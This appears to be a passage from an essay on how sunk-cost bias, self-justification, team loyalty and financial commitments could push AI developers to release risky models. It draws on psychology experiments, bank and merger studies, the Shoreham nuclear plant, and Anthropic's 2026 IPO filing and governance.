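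*A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) pooled 20 experiments and reported a large effect, stronger for IT projects than for others. Training a model is more like an IT project than like most other kinds of project, which is some reason to expect a stronger effect at AI developers. But results varied between the experiments by more than chance would explain, so any single average is a poor guide to a new setting.

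### When the money is real

Most of these experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Some of the best-known studies with real stakes found little or no sunk cost effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and then measured how much of it they used. Households that had paid more did not use more. Friedman and colleagues (2007) built a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. When players decided whether to keep digging or leave, most ignored what the trip had cost them.

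Roth and colleagues reply that the purification solution doesn't spoil, so its owners felt little pressure to use it up, and that the price is less conspicuous in field studies than in a questionnaire. Just and Wansink (2011) did find an effect in the field. Diners who paid full price at an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet ate more slices than those who paid half. A trained model is more like the purification solution than the pizza in this respect, since its weights don't spoil in storage.

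Recent studies with larger samples mostly find small effects. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) sold 1,806 people tickets to a task lasting about 14 minutes, at randomly chosen prices. Raising the price by $2 made people stay only 1.1 minutes longer, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. A second experiment, covering 11,328 YouTube videos, varied how soon viewers could skip the opening advertisement. Longer waits drove some viewers away before the video began and did not make people watch significantly more. The researchers argue that the usual method of giving some buyers a discount may fail to produce the effect, which would be a problem for both the theatre experiment and its critics.

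In an experiment reported in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found that when the stakes were real, people who had made a larger initial investment were less likely to continue, the reverse of the usual bias. They did find the usual bias when they used hypothetical scenarios. This difference matters most for progress decisions, where the classic evidence consists largely of hypothetical questions like the one about the plane.

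People may still cling to something they have worked for. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. About 23% kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, explained only about a third of this. The choice in this experiment resembles deciding whether to release a trained model more than deciding whether to continue training one.

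The questionnaire studies have replicated unevenly. In a Registered Report, a journal accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result still gets published. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, a Registered Report with 659 people, Zhu and Feldman repeated three of Arkes's 1996 studies on avoiding waste, and two of the three replicated. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), a Registered Report with 821 people, repeated experiments by Soman, who had found in 2001 that sunk time sways people less than sunk money. The difference appeared again in the first of those experiments. If it holds in companies, the computing bill for a model may influence a decision more than the years its researchers spent on it. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) examines a more basic worry, whether these short scenarios consistently measure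 how prone a person is to the bias.

In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) asked 195 people about a medical company that needed to destroy pine trees to develop a drug, after a rival had brought out a better one. Some read that the company had already used 900 of the 1,000 trees it needed, and others that it needed 100 and had used none. The first group was more willing to use the remaining 100 trees (d = 0.26). In a similar story about clearing government land for a highway, with 261 people, the effect was d = 0.36. These effects are much smaller than the jump from 17% to 85% in the plane question.

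### Companies that overpaid

The best evidence on real companies comes from mergers. In some deals, the buyer signs a binding agreement to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If a rising stock market lifts the price of those shares before the deal closes, the buyer pays more for the same business. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) used these chance changes in price to test whether companies keep a business longer when they paid more for it.

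Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these price changes reduced buyers' rate of later selling the business by 8% to 9%. If 100 in every 1,000 buyers would otherwise have sold, about 91 or 92 would do so. A general rise in the market might also change a business's prospects, so the result depends on how well the comparison rules that out.

This study is closer to the release decision than the theatre tickets are, because the sums were large, executives made the decisions, and the buyer already owned the asset, so keeping it was close to a utilization decision. The study suggests that executives also show the bias, but that it changes only a small share of their decisions. It can't show what happens when the reason for letting go is danger to other people, because companies usually sell businesses for commercial reasons.

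### When going ahead would hurt someone

In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) tested whether sunk costs still sway people when continuing would harm others. Online participants read short stories and rated how likely they were to continue, from 0 to 100. In one story, they had taken a niece and nephew to the cinema, using either tickets that cost $50 or free vouchers. Five minutes in, either the film was dull or one of the children was terrified.

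In the first experiment, with 130 people, having already spent money made participants significantly more likely to continue only when nobody would suffer. A second experiment, with another 130 people, did not confirm that difference. The third gave 181 people the eight stories that had worked best, and sunk costs raised the likelihood of continuing by 9.8 points when nobody would suffer and by 4.3 points when somebody would. *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* (2025) reports a similar pattern when continuing would be dishonest or unfair. Concern for others seems to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

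Meyers and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. In the drug story, they replaced the pine trees with laboratory monkeys for some participants, and the sunk-cost effect rose from 0.26 to 0.68, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the highway story, they replaced the government land with people's homes, and the effect rose from 0.36 to 0.83, a statistically significant increase. In another experiment with 683 people, participants also judged the harmful act more morally acceptable when most of the harm had already happened. Meyers and colleagues caution that monkeys may simply be a bigger investment than trees.

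The studies may disagree because they involved different sunk costs. The aunt or uncle at the cinema had spent money but had not yet harmed the child. The drug company had already killed 900 monkeys, and stopping would mean admitting that the monkeys had died for nothing. A developer deciding whether to release its first risky model is more like the aunt or uncle. A developer whose earlier models have already hurt people, and which has defended releasing them, may be closer to the drug company.

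Concern for others may protect a release decision from sunk costs less than the cinema story suggests. In the story, the frightened child is in the next seat and the harm is certain, whereas a model's possible victims are strangers and the chance of harm may be estimated at 6%, a figure colleagues dispute.

### A dangerous model may sell well

The plane was a bad product, so the choice to spend another $1 million finishing it looks like a mistake. The students had little prospect of recovering the money already spent. A developer that releases a capable but dangerous model has not necessarily made the same mistake, because ordinary commercial interest is enough to explain the decision.

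The sunk-cost bias seen in the experiments should therefore matter most for models that are risky and commercially disappointing, and for those whose revenue and risk nearly balance. If a strong model would earn billions, its developer has ample reason to release it whatever the training cost, and a bias that shifts opinions by half a standard deviation or less may not change the decision. If a mediocre model would earn little and carries some risk, the case for release is weak, and the wish not to waste $500 million could lead the developer to release it anyway.

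Withholding a model because it is too capable could also be easier than abandoning a project in the classic sunk-cost cases. Cancelling a plane that nobody will buy means admitting that the money went into the wrong project, but the developer can present its decision as proof of technical success. This doesn't help if the tests show that the model is unreliable or badly trained.

The more important difference is that a dangerous model may be profitable, which makes refusing to release it harder. Stopping a commercially failing project is in the company's own interest. Continued losses eventually make that hard to ignore, and staff who want to cancel can point to them. A dangerous model that sells well produces no such losses, at least until something goes wrong. The wish to recover the money already spent and the prospect of profit both favor release, so anyone arguing against it has to rely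 on the safety evidence alone.

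## Personal responsibility and team identity

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment varied who had made the first decision, whereas the experiments on sunk costs vary how much somebody has already paid. Staw explained his result by self-justification, in which people stick to an earlier decision to avoid admitting a mistake. If he was right, the executives who approved a training run are badly placed to judge the finished model, whatever it cost, and a developer could make a better release decision by giving it to somebody else.

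### How self-justification works

The process starts when someone freely chooses one course over another and other people know who made the choice. Then bad news arrives. Kelly and Milkman's *Escalation of Commitment* describes the dilemma that follows: the decision-maker can move the remaining resources to something more promising, or stay and hope that persistence succeeds. Withdrawing is harder for people who think of themselves as competent, because it means accepting that the first choice was a mistake. If they stay, a later success could still prove them right. So they put in more money, and if the next news is also bad, they have two decisions to defend.

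The sunk-cost effect could influence anyone who knows what a project cost, but self-justification should influence only the people who chose the project. Self-justification could be as strong for a cheap model as for an expensive one, though having approved an expensive failure is presumably more embarrassing.

Whether a failed safety test shows that someone made a mistake depends on what the person said when approving the training run. If an executive assured the board that the model would be safe, the failure contradicts that assurance, and the executive can defend the assurance by arguing that the test was too strict. Another executive may have approved the same run on the understanding that the company would test the model and then decide whether to release it. That executive has not been wrong about anything, and shelving the model would be consistent with the earlier decision. Self-justification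 can therefore favor refusing release, if the person has publicly promised to refuse.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

Staw's participants played a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. In the scenario, the company had $10 million of extra research money in 1967 for either its Consumer Products or its Industrial Products division. Some participants read ten years of financial figures, chose a division, briefly justified the choice in writing and put their names on the case materials. Others learned that a different executive had already chosen. All of them then saw the next five years of results. For some, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Everybody then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

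People gave far more money to the failing division when they had chosen it themselves. This looks like a clear error, because a division's prospects don't depend on who picked it five years ago.

Decades later, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with Polish-speaking participants and didn't find the effect. They recruited 425 people and dropped those who had rushed or taken very long, leaving 365, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination that matters most, being responsible for a choice that had gone badly (p = 0.70). Leaving out the 40 people who split the money equally, and so might not have been trying, hardly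 changed the results.

Białek and colleagues also considered whether participants who took over from another executive had adopted the commitment as their own, which would hide any difference between the groups. People do sometimes honor other people's sunk costs. In a 2018 study by Olivola, participants were more willing to go on eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. However, if the executives' successors had adopted the commitment, both groups should have favored the failing division, but both favored the successful one.

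Staw's responsible participants had to justify their first choice in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication because Staw's hypothesis doesn't mention it and because writing about information makes it easier to remember. But if self-justification is the cause, writing down their reasons may commit people to them. An executive who asks a board for several hundred million dollars has had to give reasons, so Staw's original design is closer to a training decision in this respect. The omission could be used to defend Staw's result, but testing that defense would take an experiment that varies only the writing step.

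Other replication attempts have had mixed results. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt besides the Polish study, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), and classes its outcome as mixed. The first of that study's two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability", meaning a pattern that lasts over time. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues list earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

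In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) rebuilt the experiment under the stricter rules of experimental economics. They report that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves. So responsibility mattered, but so did the prospect of a financial loss, which bad safety results don't necessarily bring.

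The broadest summary of the older research is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis covering more than 160 studies. It compares many possible causes of escalation and the theories behind them, and finds strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Self-justification is thus only one of several explanations with research behind it. The meta-analysis also shares the weaknesses of the experiments it averages, most of which were run before researchers began registering their plans in advance. Given the Polish result, personal responsibility more plausibly has a modest effect on release decisions, under some conditions, than a large one.

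### Responsibility or preference?

People who choose an option usually like it, but only some of those who inherit it would have chosen it themselves. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes up responsibility with preference. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, separated the two effects in a pair of experiments. Participants who had not made the first decision but preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers controlled for preference.

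On Staw's account, a company can replace the executive who approved the training run with anyone who didn't. But if preference is what matters, a sales director who has been waiting eagerly for the model is no improvement, even if they had no part in the approval, so it is more useful to ask candidates whether they wanted the model built.

Giving the original team more test results may not help either. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on how people handle information after getting bad news about a decision they made. Participants interpreted the information in a way that favored reinvesting, but they did not seek out flattering information, contrary to an influential earlier study. So a release committee could ask for every relevant safety test and still read the results too generously.

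The wording of bad news may matter as well. Joel Brockner and colleagues (1986) studied feedback that reflects badly on a person's identity, and their work supports the idea that people persist to protect their view of themselves. A test report worded as a judgment of the team might therefore make the team more determined to release the model. But Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found nearly the opposite among people with management experience.

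They gave 123 employees of an international engineering firm a scenario that the firm's own managers had helped to write. The company had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000 of it when the customer seemed about to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop and accept the $60,000 loss, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting everything back. Continuing was the worse bet, with an expected loss of $80,000. Half were to imagine that they had authorized the spending and half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgment and others that it had shown poor judgment and might count as a disaster. The numbers who chose to continue were:

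| | Good judgment | Poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the spending | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| Took over from a predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of those responsible continued, compared with 45% of the newcomers, so replacing the manager would have made little difference. Among those responsible, however, reassurance more than doubled the share who continued. Dunegan and colleagues conclude that a company may do better to keep the original manager and describe the setback harshly.

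That conclusion rests on one firm and an imaginary sales budget. The researchers also changed the wording of the options along with the feedback, so that reassured participants read about saving $40,000 while criticized participants read about accepting a loss of $60,000. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common advice to tell managers that a failed project was a reasonable bet so that they feel free to drop it. A developer that tells its staff how impressive their model is before asking them whether it is safe enough to release may be making the same mistake.

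### Replacing the decision-maker

Banks provide some of the best field evidence on replacing the person in charge. When a borrower struggles, the bank must decide when to set aside a provision for the expected loss and, later, when to write the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected new senior executives to recognize these losses sooner than their predecessors. Executive turnover did predict both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover. That counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks with many bad loans were firing their executives.

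Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the new executives may have been biased towards writing off doubtful loans early, because people would blame their predecessors for the losses and later results would look better by comparison. A bank also gives up little by writing off a loan that nobody will repay, whereas a developer that shelves a saleable model gives up future income, and a new executive would have to explain the missing revenue. New executives will therefore probably be less willing to shelve a saleable model than to write off a bad loan.

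A second banking study, *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), examined commercial lending decisions at an organization that tried to limit escalation by monitoring lenders more closely and by changing who made the decisions. Both measures reduced escalation. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating, apparently to avoid these measures, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

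The same thing could easily happen with AI models. Suppose a developer sends a model to an independent committee only when its own testers rate the risk as high. The team that wants to launch then has a reason to argue for a medium rating. If it succeeds, the committee never sees the models that most need its review. Sending every new model to the committee would remove that incentive. It would cost more, but a developer releases far fewer frontier models a year than a bank makes loans.

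A successor may also feel loyal to the person they replace. Lyndon Johnson inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John F. Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and by the end of Johnson's presidency there were 537,000. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) uses this example to argue that a new decision-maker who feels connected to their predecessor will defend the predecessor's choices.

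In the first of three experiments testing the idea, 55 students took over Staw's imaginary company from a student called BG, who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. The students had $10 million to allocate, and those told to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings gave the failing division more than those told to stay objective (d = 0.58). In the second, 54 students reviewed an employee whom somebody else had hired and who had since lost the company an important contract. Students who had written about a day in the hiring manager's life from the manager's perspective were more generous with pay and vacation.

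The third experiment used 33 economics majors, who would be expected to know about sunk costs. Some first wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. The first group invested more in the failing division (d = 0.96), although they knew nothing about the previous decision-maker. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing how that person's choice had turned out, which suggests they took on some of the blame.

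These samples are very small, and two of the three main results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the true effects are probably smaller than reported. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for AI developers because nearly everyone at a given company shares an employer and often a building. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders.

### Who should decide on release?

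Giving the decision to people who didn't build the model should help, but less than the usual advice implies. The bank studies suggest that a new person recognizes failure sooner. The laboratory evidence is weaker and indicates that the benefit depends on what the new person wants and whom they feel close to. The change would be only a formal one if the decision went to a safety executive who reports to the head of research and worked on the model's predecessor.

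In the invented example from the economic analysis, ignoring outsiders' losses raised the maximum risk the developer would accept far more than the sunk-cost bias did. So whom the decision-maker answers to matters more than whether they approved the training run. A board member who had no part in the project is probably less biased than its sponsor, but still has a duty to the same shareholders.

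Outsiders have a disadvantage too, because they know less about the model and learn most of what they know from the people who built it. One way to address this is to separate the estimates from the decision. The builders could explain how the model works and which tests might mislead, people with no stake in the launch could estimate the chance of harm, and someone else could weigh that estimate against the benefits. The builders would then contribute their knowledge without having to judge their own work.

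The original executives should also face the consequences of their forecasts. A manager who knows that a successor will soon inspect the files is safer reporting bad news first. Rotating managers may therefore improve a company's information even when the successor's judgment is no better than the original manager's.

### Asking an AI model instead

A language model has no career to protect, so a developer might hope for a more detached opinion from one. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials of Staw's scenario and variations on it with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model decided alone, after bad news it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw's participants did the opposite, giving more when they had made the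 first choice themselves.

This changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one acted as the boss and the other as an adviser, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The second figure may be unreliable because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It reports that the mean share of money going to Consumer Products was 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size.

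In a final test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. The character also had stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay, so the model may have been acting out the character's self-interest. Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, and newer models have long since surpassed it. Their results still suggest that a developer should ask several models separately for their opinions before letting them confer, and should avoid telling a model that it belongs to the launch team.

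### Staff dissent in 2026

Nobody has repeated these experiments inside an AI company, but some staff made their disagreements public in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

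The letter shows that people who work on frontier models can still want limits on them. But signing it didn't require anyone to say that their own company had made a mistake. A signatory could want the whole industry to slow down and still want their own team's model to come out on time, and might even think that giving up that release would be fair only if everyone slowed down. The hard case for self-justification is a group turning down a particular model it has built, and the letter doesn't involve such a case. It also doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign, or why.

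On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

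The public record doesn't settle who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and staff can break them while doing useful safety work. For release decisions, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the reasons for the dismissals. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues are now unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably share less of the information that independent judgment of a model depends on.

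Team identity at these companies seems to push both for and against release. Those who trained a model have their effort and reputation tied to its launch, while safety researchers can take equal pride in finding the fault that stops it. Safety staff may also feel at least as close to fellow specialists at other companies and at METR as to their own company's product team. Gunia and colleagues' experiments suggest that each group would defend its own people's earlier judgments. A safety team that has warned about a model could be as slow to accept reassuring evidence as the training team is to accept alarming evidence. Which group prevails depends on who has the authority to delay a launch, and that differs between companies.

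The events of 2026 also can't show which loyalty is more common, because public dissent is easy to see and quiet agreement to go ahead leaves no public record. They do suggest that departures could shift the balance. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged others to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

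Resigning lets people stop defending decisions they disagree with, and it may draw public attention to those decisions. But if preference matters as much as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, the views of those who stay matter a great deal. Each time a doubter leaves, people who wanted the next model built make up a larger share of the remaining staff, and the company will have to choose its reviewers from that staff unless it looks outside.

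## Investor expectations and spending commitments

Frontier developers raise money by forecasting sales of models they haven't built yet, and they sign contracts for computing power years before they need it. By the time a model is ready, the developer may already be counting on revenue from it to meet its forecasts to investors and pay suppliers. This pressure doesn't depend on bias, so it would remain even if a reviewer with no attachment to the model made the release decision.

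### How a developer comes to need its next model

Anthropic is the best-documented example because it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a US company has to publish a prospectus before doing so. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it in November. The public sale raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

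Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, while its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Investors therefore paid at least 17 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to grow several times over. A model sells well only briefly before rivals overtake it, so most of that growth has to come from future releases.

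Suppliers of computing power also have a claim on the same future sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases in the October filing, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips included. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the total at about $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the latest filing falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until 2031, well above the company's current revenue. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

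In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than 2% of what it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Signing contracts so far ahead can be reasonable. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it arranges too little, customers go to competitors. Buying late is also expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, although revenue rose to $17.0 billion. The company attributed the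 loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones.

Sales of existing models also pay for new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. According to Downing's figures, most of its computing spending went to research and development. Parekh reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in that period. The company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion at the end of June. Revenue therefore covered nearly all of its operating costs, including research, and the investors' money was mostly a reserve. As recently as the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying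 for much of the work on new models.

Comparable figures for OpenAI are scarcer. The Milwaukee Sun reports that the company has filed confidentially for a share sale that will probably happen in 2027, so it has not published a prospectus. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue, compared with 11 times for Anthropic a year later. But his statement was informal, and he may have counted looser agreements than a prospectus would include.

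### Do the bills make refusal more expensive?

Anthropic owes its suppliers most of the committed money whether or not it releases the model. The amount owed either way has no more bearing on the decision than a sunk cost does, so it should not be added to the cost of shelving the model. A developer that shelves a model does give up the revenue from it, but that revenue is already part of V, the gain from release in the earlier example.

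The bills affect the decision when the developer might be unable to pay them. In that example, V was $1.5 billion, and the developer would lose $20 billion if the model caused serious harm, so it would accept a chance of harm of up to 7.5%. Suppose that $20 billion is the whole value of the company, and that shelving the model would raise its chance of bankruptcy by 10 percentage points. Shelving then costs an extra $2 billion on average, so V becomes $3.5 billion and the limit rises to 17.5%. If shelving were certain to bankrupt the company, it would never be the better choice for its owners, however likely the harm, because a disaster could do no worse to them than bankrupt the company.

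Whether the company could pay its commitments without the model matters more than their size. Suppose Anthropic shelved its next model and its sales stayed at the third quarter's level of $68 billion a year. Revenue would fall short of its computing payments by about $3 billion in the first year and nearly $50 billion a year after that, for a total of about $163 billion by the end of 2030. Its June reserves and the two share sales come to $239 billion, minus fees and whatever went to existing shareholders who sold their own shares. That would cover the shortfall but leave at most $76 billion for salaries and everything else over more than four years.

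This calculation is crude, because sales could fall if rivals released better models, and Anthropic could cut its research or find someone else to use its chips. Still, it suggests that the company can afford to refuse a single release but not to stop releasing better models. This fits Amodei's statement that the company prepares for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints. That scenario presumably still assumes that new models come out, though, and he made the statement before the commitments reached their present size.

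Investors did not penalize Anthropic for its most prominent decision to withhold a model. In April 2026, when it was valued at about $380 billion, it declined to release Claude Mythos to the public because of the risks. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but one that could benefit it in the long run. By June its valuation was nearly $1 trillion. Sales of its coding tool to businesses were growing very quickly in those months, so the valuation might have risen even faster had the model gone on sale. Still, a developer whose existing products are growing that fast can hold a model back without alarming its investors, while a company with flat sales and one promising model would find it much harder.

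### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a New York electricity utility, reached the point where giving up a project threatened its survival. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied the case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). In 1966 LILCO announced a nuclear power station at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore, which it expected to cost about $75 million and to open in 1973. It soon enlarged the design, and it did not receive its construction permit until 1973. By the end of the 1970s the cost was approaching $2 billion. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant brought stricter rules and much stronger opposition.

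In 1983 the local county concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident, and refused to take part in emergency planning. LILCO finished building the plant anyway and tested the reactor at low power. The total cost passed $5 billion, roughly 70 times the first estimate. In 1989 the company agreed with New York State to give up the plant, which never operated commercially.

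Ross and Staw argue that LILCO's reasons for continuing to build its nuclear plant changed over time. At first the plant looked like a good investment, because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. As costs rose, executives had their own past decisions and public statements to defend. Eventually LILCO had spent so much on the plant that abandoning it could have bankrupted the company, and the nuclear industry and the federal government had their own reasons for wanting it to open. Even without sunk-cost bias, LILCO's executives in 1984 would still have risked bankruptcy by cancelling the plant.

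A settlement that removed this threat ended the project. The state took over the plant for a token price and let LILCO recover much of the money through higher electricity bills. New evidence about safety had not been enough, because the dispute over evacuation was already six years old. Similarly, a government that wants a developer to withhold a dangerous model might get further by covering part of the developer's costs than by producing another report, although developers who expected such a payment would have less reason to avoid training dangerous models.

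LILCO's choice after finishing the plant was a utilization decision, like the choice to release a trained model, and it concerned danger to neighbors rather than a lack of demand. The case differs from Anthropic's because a nuclear plant has no other use, while the chips that trained a shelved model can train another. Shoreham is a closer parallel for a small developer that has put most of its money into one training run. Ross and Staw chose Shoreham partly because the escalation was so large, so this single extreme case can't show how often companies get into this position.

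### Who could say no at Anthropic?

Having enough money to withhold a model only helps if someone with authority is willing to withhold it. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. Most of the shares held by large business partners have no votes. An investor who is angry about a withheld model can therefore sell shares, but can't vote the founders out of control.

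It is less clear how the trust would stop a particular model. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can technically delay or stop a release. But the article also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, as saying that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. The cover of the prospectus describes only their power over directors. If the trust acts mainly through the directors it elects, it will be better at shaping the board over several years than at stopping a launch planned for next week.

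The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a good governance body rather than a safety body. The founders are therefore best placed to refuse a release. They can ignore impatient shareholders, but they also lead the company that trained the model, so the outside scrutiny that Gunia and colleagues recommend would have to come from someone else. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to launch, though they may still want more to give away.

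Anthropic's legal status gives its directors some protection if they decide not to release a model. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to turn down money. But experts told Ortutay that the filing leaves the company wide leeway in how it measures benefit to society, so it could also use its status to defend a release.

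Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount its shares. There was little sign of a discount on the first day of trading, when the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may accept that the company will sometimes refuse a profitable release, or they may not expect it to. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports the second explanation. He finds that Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, and will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. The company is also expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

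Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can test that from a document. The nearest precedent is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid". The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but staff revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and he returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

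When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and then had to take him back, it showed that the people whose work and money a company depends on can overturn a decision without having a vote. That dispute wasn't about whether to release a model, and blocking one launch would provoke less resistance than firing a popular chief executive. But Anthropic's founders would be much harder to dislodge than OpenAI's outside directors were. If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust wanted to refuse a release and the founders didn't, the directors could be in the same position as OpenAI's board.

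### Managers who hide bad news

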